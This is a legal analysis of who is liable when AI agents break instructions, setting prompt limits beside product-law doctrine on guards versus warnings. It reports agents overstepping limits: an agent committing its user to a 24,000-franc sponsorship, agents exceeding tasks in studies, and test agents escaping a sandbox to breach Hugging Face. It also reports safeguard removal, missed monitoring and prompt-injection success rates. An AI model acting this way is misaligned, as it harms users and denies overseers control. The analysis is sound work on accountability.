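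The effect on legitimate work varies widely. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under strict permissions derived from guidance by NIST, the US standards institute. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 82.5% to 79.3%, about as much as it varies between repeated runs. The cost of the runs rose 24%, from $41.65 to $51.67. All 82 tasks in this comparison had a known solution that the permissions allowed, so the figures exclude any work that the permissions made impossible.

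Model-based checks can disrupt an agent's work far more. In 949 test runs, Ray used a small language model to screen an agent's tool calls, and successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. But the model blocked 78% of all calls, and the agent's success at its assigned tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient model blocked 12% of calls and barely affected the agent's work, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of runs. Exact checks can even help an agent finish its work. Reddy and colleagues found this with airline bookings, because blocking a forbidden change keeps it from spoiling the booking record.

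Rules also go out of date. At the lender that Guda and colleagues describe, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agent kept applying the old policy while the new one awaited human sign-off. Internal auditors discovered this, not the company's monitoring software. The agent was looking up the rule in a document, but a limit written in code also becomes outdated if nobody updates it. The same system had a fixed requirement that applicants have both a working phone number and a working email address, which excluded about one in nine. The lender decided that an alternative route would cost too much for the product.

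An outdated rule can be too loose as well as too strict. Joshi and colleagues note that if a policy lists each protected type of record, a new type has no protection until somebody adds it.

### Approval fatigue

Human approval can enforce vague rules, since a supervisor can judge whether a message is misleading, but it takes up the supervisor's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone does not prove that users are careless, since most requests probably concern harmless commands.

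Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent. In each session, one request asked for permission to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's model-based check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting the automated check when it reported these results. The testers also had no systems of their own at stake, so people protecting their own work may be more careful. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

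*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of those, approval was automatic. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that anyone reviewed the requests.

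Rules that users set in advance can still let through most of an AI agent's excessive actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated agent. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. In that group, 148 of 245 excessive actions went through, 133 of them with the person's approval.

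The people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points less of this overreach than people who reviewed every action, and 14.5 points less than an automated reviewer. Human review of every action did at least as well as automation here, the opposite of Anthropic's result. Yan's participants had only 18 requests to answer, so they had little time to tire. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems in person.

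## How does product liability law treat a warning where a guard was possible?

ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, ranks the ways a designer can reduce risk. The designer should first remove the hazard, for instance by leaving no gap wide enough for a hand. If a hazard remains, the designer should add a guard or a device that stops the machine. Signs and manuals come last, for whatever risk is left, and the standard does not accept them as a substitute for the earlier steps.

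OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, teaches a longer version called the hierarchy of controls. It ranks eliminating a hazard first, then replacing it with something less dangerous, then engineering controls such as machine guards. Administrative controls, such as training and warning signs, come fourth, and protective equipment comes last. The last two rank low largely because they depend on people doing the right thing every time.

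The shop with the refund agent could similarly remove the hazard by giving the agent no refund tool, guard against it with a limit in the payment system, or write the limit in the prompt. Neither ranking determines the outcome of a lawsuit, but US courts arrived at a similar order in injury cases involving crushed hands and feet.

### From comment j to comment l

US product liability is mostly state law made by judges. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises it in works called Restatements, which courts often adopt. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) made sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if they had taken care. Under comment j to that section, a seller who provides a warning may assume that people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. On that view, a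 seller could avoid liability for a missing guard by adding a sticker that tells workers to keep their hands clear.

Under section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Comment l adds that a seller who can reasonably adopt the safer design must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. It explains that a warning may not reach people, and that they may be inattentive or have little motive to comply. If no safer design is reasonably possible, an adequate warning is normally enough.

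States still differ on how far a warning or an obvious danger excuses a manufacturer. McGuireWoods' *Product Liability and Mass Tort Monitor* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court overturned a verdict against a tractor maker because the danger of climbing off a moving tractor was open and obvious. In a case against a boat maker over a passenger's drowning, however, an Ohio appeals court held that whether the people on board had read and heeded the warnings did not settle the case, and left the question to a jury, according to the law firm Porter Wright (2025).

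### A punch press and a garbage truck

In June 1966 John Bexiga Jr., an 18-year-old who worked nights after high school, was operating a 10-ton punch press. He placed each metal disc in the press by hand, then pressed a foot pedal to bring down the ram. After about 270 discs in 40 minutes, one went in crooked. He reached back to straighten it as his foot came down on the pedal, and the ram crushed his hand.

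In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp* (1972), the press that injured Bexiga had no device to keep hands out. The custom of the trade left it to buyers to add one, and state law required the factory owner to do so, so the lower courts dismissed the case before a jury could decide it. An engineer had testified, however, that buyers "almost never" added the devices. The Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial. It held that if a machine needs a safety device and the maker can feasibly install one, the maker cannot escape liability by expecting somebody else to do it. The jury could infer a design defect unless the device would make the press unusable for its intended purposes. The court also refused to let the maker blame Bexiga for carelessness, because a safety device is meant to protect against that kind of carelessness.

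The court did not expect the maker to supply every kind of guard. The right gate or guardrail depended on the job, so the maker could leave that choice to the buyer. But a two-hand control, which starts the press only when the operator pushes two buttons well away from the ram, would suit all normal uses. The same distinction could apply to agents. A supplier of refund agents cannot know whether a particular shop wants a limit of $500 or $200, but it can provide a setting for the limit outside the model and have the software hold every refund until the shop has set it.

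In 1970, Leslie Uloth, a town labourer in Massachusetts, slipped on the rear step of a garbage truck and lost a foot to the blade that compacts the trash. The makers argued that the truck had worked as intended, that the danger was obvious and that a designer may expect users to heed a warning. In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* (1978), the state's highest court accepted these points as factors for a jury to consider but not as complete defences, and it upheld the verdict for Uloth. The court reasoned that warnings do little against instinct, forgetfulness or a moment's inattention, and that a worker may have to use a dangerous machine or leave the job. A plaintiff can get to a jury by showing that an available design change would have made the machine safer at a reasonable price without making it work much worse.

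The jury in Uloth found no fault with the makers' warnings, and the court saw no contradiction between that finding and liability for the design. By the same reasoning, a supplier could write a faultless prompt and still be liable for the design. The court also worried that if the only test were whether a product functioned as intended, a designer who added a safety feature that failed would be liable, while one who added nothing would not. A court would create the same incentive problem if it held companies liable for faulty enforced controls but excused those that relied on a prompt.

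A guard also does not have to be customary. The court in *Bexiga* treated trade custom as evidence but not conclusive. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Osorio v. One World Techs., Inc* summarises a 2011 decision that upheld a verdict against the maker of a table saw. Years before the trial, the plaintiff's expert witness had shown the maker a technology that retracts the blade when it touches flesh.

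Courts still apply *Uloth* to more automated equipment. In *Alicea v. Cincinnati Incorporated* (2026), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the death of Luis Prieto, who operated a laser-cutting system. He was in a gap at most 12 inches wide when a coworker started the machine and a descending steel beam pinned him. The maker had installed a fence at one end of the gap, but somebody later removed it. The trial judge ruled that the system was adequately designed because it had come with the fence. The First Circuit disagreed because a person could also climb into the gap by two other routes. A jury could find that the system needed a pressure-sensitive mat on the floor of the gap and an emergency stop within reach. A refund limit at a gateway has the same weakness as that fence if the agent can reach the payment system by another route.

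Prieto's family lost its claims about the missing fence because nobody could show which way he had gone in. The claim about the mat survived because a working mat would have stopped the machine whichever way he came. With AI agents, someone who complains that a prompt lacked an instruction must likewise address the possibility that the model would have ignored it, but a limit in the payment system would have rejected the $5,000 refund whatever the model did.

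The maker also argued that a mat would make the system more dangerous because operators would feel safe entering the gap. The First Circuit left that question to the jury. A shop that sets a refund limit might likewise stop reading its refund reports and miss the wrongful refunds of $450 that fall under the limit.

### Guards that the buyer removed or declined

A maker who supplies a guard is in a much stronger position, at least in New York. Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old factory worker, injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine in 1971. The machine came with a gate over the moulds, and with switches that kept it from running while the gate was open. Robinson's employer, which moulded beads onto a nylon cord, had cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate to pull the beads through. The maker knew about the practice, complained about it in a letter and refused to change the gate.

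In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), a jury assigned the maker 40% of the liability, but the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, dismissed the claim. The court held that a maker must deliver a safe product but need not make its safety features impossible to circumvent, even if it can foresee that a buyer will circumvent them. A dissenting judge pointed out that two-hand controls would have cost $200, and a different gate $400 to $500, on a machine that sold for $28,000.

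*Robinson* is still good law. In 2024, according to Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case*, a maker won because workers had taken the guard off a grinder to speed up their work. But New York judges have added limits. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, described one in an early opinion in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1998). If a maker purposely builds a product to be usable without its guard, removing the guard does not necessarily excuse the maker. In 2014 the New York Court of Appeals let a claim proceed where an owner had removed a broken plastic shield, because the shield might have been badly designed.

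These limits matter for agents because suppliers often provide the means to turn controls off. A shop that rewrites its payment code to remove a cap comes close to cutting a hole in a gate. A user who picks a setting that the supplier put in the menu, such as the one that turns off an agent's permission requests, is harder to accuse of altering the product.

*Liriano* concerned a manufacturer's duty after a buyer removes a guard. Luis Liriano, who was 17 and had worked at a grocery store for a week, lost his right hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder in 1993. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard, which somebody removed while the store owned it. The grinder carried no warning against using it without the guard. Hobart began putting such warnings on its grinders in 1962.

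Liriano's design claim failed, but in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998) the New York Court of Appeals ruled that a plaintiff in his position may still sue for failure to warn. The Second Circuit then upheld the verdict in his favour in a later *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* opinion. It reasoned that even if everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous, a warning can also tell workers that a guard exists and that they may ask for it. The jury put 5% of the companies' liability on Hobart and 95% on the store, and assigned Liriano a third of the fault. A supplier whose refund limit can be switched off would therefore be wise to tell the shop's staff that the limit exists, though judging by Hobart's 5% share, most of the blame would probably fall on whoever switched it off.

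In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), the New York Court of Appeals held that a driver's claim against a bus maker over a missing reversing alarm could not go to a jury. A reversing school bus had hit the driver, Concetta Scarangella, in her employer's yard in 1988. The maker had offered the employer an alarm that sounds automatically when a driver selects reverse. The company's president turned it down because "it screams" and the neighbours were already complaining about noise. Instead, he told his drivers to be careful and to sound the horn before backing up.

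The same court restated the conditions of this exception in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019). The buyer must know the product thoroughly and know that the safety feature is available. The product must have normal uses in which it is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature. The buyer must also be in a position to weigh the benefits and risks for its own intended use. In a footnote, the court conceded that the bus company's instruction had not managed the risk, though the exception still protected the bus's maker. Scarangella had heard no horn, and there was no evidence that the driver had sounded it.

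*Fasolas* concerned a man who died when a small tree entered the open cab of a rented loader. The rental firm had bought the loader for about $22,000 without an optional door kit, which cost $800 to $1,000. The lower courts had ruled that the exception could never apply to products sold for rental. The Court of Appeals disagreed, because a rental firm may know its customers well enough to decide for them whether to buy optional safety equipment, and it ordered a new trial.

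A bank with its own security engineers could meet these conditions if it declined a supplier's payment limit and relied on a prompt instead, but a small shopkeeper might not. One of the New York courts found it open to dispute whether the exception applied where an employer testified that he "didn't know" a truck's backup alarm was available. If an agent offers only a text box for rules, the shopkeeper has no safety option to decline.

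When the exception applies, it protects the supplier from liability, so the injured person has to seek compensation from the buyer. That worked badly for factory workers, because workers' compensation law generally stops employees from suing their employers, as the majority in *Robinson* acknowledged. Customers harmed by a shop's agent would not face that particular obstacle.

### The sum for a refund agent

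In a design defect case, New York juries apply a risk-utility test with seven factors, including the product's usefulness, its likelihood of causing injury, whether a safer design was available at a reasonable price, and whether the user could have avoided the harm by taking care. The court in *Robinson* put it more simply, as a balance between the likelihood of harm and the burden of preventing it.

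The calculation for the refund agent could run as follows, using invented figures. The shop handles 50,000 refund conversations a year. With the limit only in the prompt, the agent wrongly pays more than $500 in one conversation in 5,000, or ten times a year. Each mistake costs the shop $1,500 after it recovers what it can. A check in the payment system would prevent 90% of that loss. The rest would remain because the agent could still wrongly pay amounts under the limit.

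The check costs $6,000 to build, or $2,000 a year over three years. Maintenance adds $1,500 a year. The check also holds up 40 legitimate large refunds, which staff must handle at $25 each, for another $1,000. The total is $4,500 a year. The check is worth having if

conversations × failure rate × loss per failure × share prevented > yearly cost

which comes to 50,000 × 1/5,000 × $1,500 × 0.9 = $13,500, three times the cost.

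| Wrongful refunds above the limit, without the check | Loss prevented per year | Cost of the check per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 conversations | $13,500 | $4,500 |
| 1 in 15,000 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $1,350 | $4,500 |
| 1 in 50,000, plus a 2% yearly chance of an attack that costs $400,000 | $8,550 | $4,500 |

The result depends heavily on the failure rate. If a better model makes a mistake only once in 50,000 conversations, the check costs more than the losses it prevents, and the supplier has a reasonable argument that the prompt was enough. Even a small chance of a large attack would make the check worth its cost again. Nobody has good data on that chance, so each side's expert would give a different estimate at trial.

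The yearly total also depends on who builds the check. If a supplier spends $200,000 to build one for 1,000 shops, the building cost falls from $6,000 to $200 per shop, and the yearly total drops to about $2,570. This supports putting the duty on the maker, as *Bexiga* did, at least for the parts of a control that every customer needs.

The machine cases all concern bodily injury. US tort law generally leaves purely financial losses to contract, so a shop that sued its supplier over bad refunds would mostly be arguing about what the supplier had promised in the contract. The risk-utility test applies more directly to agents that can injure people or damage property. A new EU directive treats software as a product, but US judges still face that question in pending AI suits.

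### Tesla Autopilot

The closest case about an automated system is Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can keep a car in its lane and adjust its speed. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use the steering feature on highways and limited-access roads, with their full attention, but the car did not restrict it to those roads. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which cannot order companies to change their products, investigated a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and other carmakers build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions for which they were designed.

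On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his 2019 Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on a road outside those conditions. According to Claims Journal (2026), he drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

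On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against it. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by a law firm that defends companies, calls it the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The plaintiffs had attacked both the design and the warnings. The verdict shows that a clear instruction in the manual did not protect Tesla from liability. But because juries do not explain their reasoning, it does not establish that the law required Tesla to restrict Autopilot to certain types of road.

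Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists a business coalition's brief opposing any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. If the Eleventh Circuit accepts that argument, suppliers of AI agents could use it wherever enforced limits are still unusual. Such a ruling would be hard to reconcile with *Bexiga*, though New Jersey law does not govern a Florida crash. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more narrowly that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

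Florida's attorney general has also filed arguments in the appeal. Electrek, an electric-car news site, says the arguments overlap with a state bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems. The bill died in committee in March 2026. The appeal was still pending in August.

### Who is at fault when a model ignores a sentence?

McGee could read the manual, and the jury could blame him for looking away from the road. His 67% share of the fault reduced Tesla's part of the compensation from about $129 million to $43 million. If the refund agent ignores its prompt, a jury can't assign a share of the fault to the model. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that under current law an AI system is property, with no duties or liability of its own, so the blame has to go to the people and companies around it.

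This weakens the prompt as a defence. Even comment j, the rule most favourable to sellers, rests on the assumption that the reader can choose to obey. A machine may have worked perfectly when a worker ignores a sign, but when a model doesn't follow its prompt, part of the product has failed to do what its maker or deployer wanted. An attacker who tricked the model would also be at fault, but the shop will often be unable to find that person.

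The same difference also gives suppliers a better argument than a real warning would. A prompt changes how the product behaves, so it is part of the design. The preference for guards over warnings rests on human weaknesses such as inattention, and a court cannot assume that a model shares them, but it can ask for measurements. A supplier can run its agent 10,000 times to see how often the prompt fails, which nobody could do with a worker and a warning sign on a punch press. If the agent almost never exceeds its limit, even under pressure and attack, the prompt might pass the risk-utility test where a warning label would not. Test results so far suggest that this defence would succeed for some models and tasks and fail for others. GPT-5.5, for example, was reliable on the refund policy but not when a user pressed it to delete accounts.

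Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people responsible for it took. Under that approach, a prompt would be some evidence of care, but a plaintiff could still ask why a company that knew its agent's failure rate had not paid for an enforced check.

A supplier's instructions to the shop are different because a person reads them and can be at fault for ignoring them. If the manual says never to connect the agent to the payment system without a limit, that is a warning in the ordinary sense, and comment l applies directly. The supplier would have to explain why the software let the shop connect the agent without first setting a limit.

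## Who is liable today when an agent breaks its instructions?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral in 2022, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The actual policy required him to ask before the flight, so the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees.

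That chatbot could only answer questions, whereas an agent might have issued the discount itself. A company whose agent breaks its instructions may still try the same two defences, that the machine acted alone or that somebody had the right information and ignored it. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since limited both. Neither set of rules distinguishes a limit in a prompt from one outside the model. The difference still affects who pays, because it helps determine what a company could foresee, how much care it took and whether its software was defective.

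### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Civil Code section 1714.46 (usually called AB 316) took effect on January 1, 2026. When a plaintiff sues alleging harm from an AI system, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators that uses *Moffatt* as its example, acknowledges that no defendant had yet won with the argument the legislature was banning. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would read the ban as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text therefore lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

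Suppose the shop's agent charges a customer's card $5,000 when it should have refunded her $50. The shop cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the charge, but that will be hard to show if it relied on an instruction in the agent's prompt, because researchers have published the rates at which agents break such instructions. The shop would have a much better case if it had set a limit in its payment system and the limit failed because of a flaw nobody knew about.

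AB 316 does not create strict liability, which is liability without fault. The law firm Baker Botts points out that companies can still show they tested their systems and built reasonable safeguards. The firm also notes that the ban applies to every company in the supply chain, including a deployer with little insight into how the model works. A Texas law that took effect on the same day focuses on intentional misconduct. Under such a law, the choice between enforced and instructed controls would matter less, because a company that carelessly relies on a prompt does not intend the harm.

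### The Davos sponsorship

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported on Sebastian Heyneman, who had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

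Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor. Heyneman set the goal and the agent chose the means, and a client is generally not liable for a contractor's methods. Since nobody can sue the agent, Yao would hold the developer, the deployer or the supplier of the tools liable if they let it make financial commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. A user who had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay or sign contracts would share the fault. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested this proposal against court decisions.

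A spending cap alone would probably not have helped Heyneman, because the agent moved no money. It promised in a conversation that he would pay, which a payment system cannot block. Only a check on outgoing messages could have stopped it, and that check would need a model or a person to recognise the commitment. A court that asked whether the supplier had "a cap" could therefore give credit for an enforced control that was irrelevant to the loss.

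### Dividing the fault between supplier and shop

Because AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence of other people's fault, a supplier and a deployer can each blame the other. A jury then assigns each a percentage of the fault, as the Miami jury did with Tesla and its driver. Under California's Proposition 51 (1986), an injured person can usually collect the full economic loss from any defendant at fault, who may then seek contributions from the others. So a customer may not need to know whether the shop or its supplier should have built the limit, but the two companies need to know in order to divide the loss.

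How they would argue depends on which of them could have enforced the limit:

| What happened | Who has the better argument |
|---|---|
| The product offered only a text box for rules, and the shop wrote a clear limit there | The shop, which could not enforce the limit inside the product |
| The product offered a limit outside the model, and the shop left it switched off | The supplier, if the shop understood the choice |
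| The shop switched the limit on, but the supplier's software let some calls bypass it | The shop, which used a control that did not work as sold |
| The limit worked, but the shop also gave the agent a credential that avoided it | The supplier, unless its setup instructions told the shop to do this |

The contract between the supplier and the shop may override all of this. A supplier can limit its liability to the shop in its terms of sale, or promise to cover the shop's losses from customer claims. Baker Botts advises companies to review such clauses, since a deployer can no longer argue in court that the vendor's AI acted alone.

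### Is an agent a product in the United States?

The rules on guards and warnings apply to products. If a court decides that an agent is a service, an injured person normally has to prove negligence, which means showing that the company behaved unreasonably. A missing limit could be evidence of negligence, but the injured person could not rely on the design alone.

The best-known ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerns a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of university slides, notes that the distinction between a product and a service or expression is central to the case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. This was an early ruling on whether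 the case could proceed, and other courts need not follow it.

Agents should fit that test more easily than chatbots do. A payment is an action, and the lack of a payment limit is a feature of the software. A complaint about how a chatbot phrased its answer is much closer to a complaint about expression.

California courts may provide more guidance. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits over psychological harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

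### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) counts software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's own device or in the cloud. It treats the developer of an AI system as the manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the 1985 rules.

Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so if a country is late, anyone suing a developer there must rely on the older national law. Judges must read that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

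A claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm. These include death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss does not qualify. The directive would therefore not compensate the shop for its $5,000 refund, or a software company whose production database an agent had deleted. It could help a family whose agent permanently deleted their photographs while tidying their home computer.

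A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the design, the instructions, foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. Several of the listed factors are relevant to agents. One is the foreseeable effect of other products connected to the product, which could include an email program that delivers a prompt injection. Another is whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which could matter to a company that sells a guard model for agents.

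Manufacturers also have some protection, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. A developer that relies on a prompt to limit its agent would not lose a case simply because a competitor sells a gateway that enforces such limits.

The directive's introductory recitals, which guide courts but do not create rights, say that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. They also say that foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating a machine. A developer could not escape liability for the lost photographs just by advising users to keep backups.

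The prompt built into the agent is part of its design here too, so a developer whose prompt almost always worked could argue that the agent was as safe as people may expect. A family that lost its photographs would presumably reply that people expect a program to ask before it permanently deletes things.

### From a safety rule to a presumption of defect

Normally the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, the court presumes that the product was defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement in EU or national law, and that the requirement was meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

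Suppose a future EU law required any agent sold to consumers to have a control outside the model that blocks every permanent deletion until the user confirms it. The family's agent had only a sentence in its prompt telling it to ask first.

1. Without that law, the family must persuade the court that people may expect more safety than the prompt gave. Both sides would probably need experts to discuss failure rates and alternative designs.
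2. With the law in force, the family shows that the agent had no such control. That is a question about how the software was built, and the directive lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
3. The court presumes a defect. It also presumes that the defect caused the loss if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, as an unconfirmed deletion would be here.
4. The developer has to disprove one or the other, for instance by showing that a family member deleted the photographs.

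A law requiring enforced controls would therefore affect liability across the EU even if it did not mention compensation. The recitals mention the similar case of a product that lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. American law has a comparable rule. Under section 4 of the Restatement (Third), a product that does not comply with an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the statute or regulation was meant to reduce.

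Whether the presumption applied, however, would depend on how the mandate was written. A voluntary standard or a clause in a government contract would not trigger it, because neither is a mandatory requirement in law. A duty on the companies that use agents might not trigger it either, since it would regulate their conduct rather than the product. A rule written to prevent payment fraud would not help the family with its photographs. Any mistake in the mandate would also affect court cases. For example, if the law required "technical controls" without defining the term, developers and claimants would argue over whether a second model that sometimes misjudges deletions was enough.

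Even without such a law, the family has other ways to obtain a presumption of defect. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. An agent that deletes files after an order to change nothing might qualify, and the presumption would then apply however the developer had tried to restrain it. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. This rule could count against developers who rely on prompts, because it is much harder to explain why a model failed to follow an instruction than to read a rule in ordinary code.

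### When the enforced limit fails: the Hugging Face suits

The suits over the July break-in at Hugging Face raise a harder problem because the agents escaped from an isolated environment. OpenAI, which was testing the agents, had used that environment rather than a prompt to contain them.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. LASST alleges a violation of California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. But AB 316 only removes a defence, and LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge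 or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

An enforced barrier would normally help a company here, because people who build a sandbox usually expect it to hold. LASST uses its chronology to try to weaken that inference. It alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that normally block hacking, and that agents took over a software tool inside the environment in June. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on July 10 and 11. If OpenAI understood by July 5 what the agents had done, the sandbox is poor evidence that OpenAI still expected it to hold after that date.

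The court may never reach this question, because LASST was not the victim of the attack and may not have the right to sue. LASST bases that right on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim of diverted staff time from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit." LASST wants an injunction and has not asked for damages.

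California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not need to show an injury of his own. He sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with interests the whole public shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards during testing that it builds into its released models. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. He alleges that the company missed signs of the escape for weeks, learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

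Bonta's deception claim alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it described having robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. A company can therefore face liability for overstating an enforced control, separately from any liability for the harm that followed. A company that admitted relying on a prompt would avoid the deception claim, but probably not the others.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since. The argument that the whole industry shares the problem could help OpenAI if it shows that no lab yet knows how to contain such agents reliably, but it could also hurt, because a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee.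 In another suit, filed on November 12, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

Under Bonta's argument, a company would not be punished more harshly for a failed safety feature than for a missing one. A win for California therefore should not give companies less reason to build barriers that might fail, which was the court's worry in *Uloth*. Bonta objects that OpenAI ran dangerous models behind a barrier it had reason to doubt, and by the same reasoning a lab with no barrier would be in a worse position.

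The suits also show a limit of product law, because OpenAI was testing experimental models on its own systems and had not sold them. Hugging Face could not easily bring a design defect claim over a product that was never on sale, and the EU directive does not apply to software that nobody has placed on the market or put into service. A duty to enforce limits on agents sold to customers would likewise not cover agents that a developer tests internally, unless lawmakers extended it to them.

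### The Trump administration's reliance on liability

The federal government wants to rely more on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, argue that it would be more effective than new rules, according to Eastland's Bloomberg article *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). President Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9, his AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it did not specify the consequences for failing to do so.

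Legal experts told Bloomberg that cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what agents do. Few precedents establish who pays for the damage an agent causes or how careful its developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

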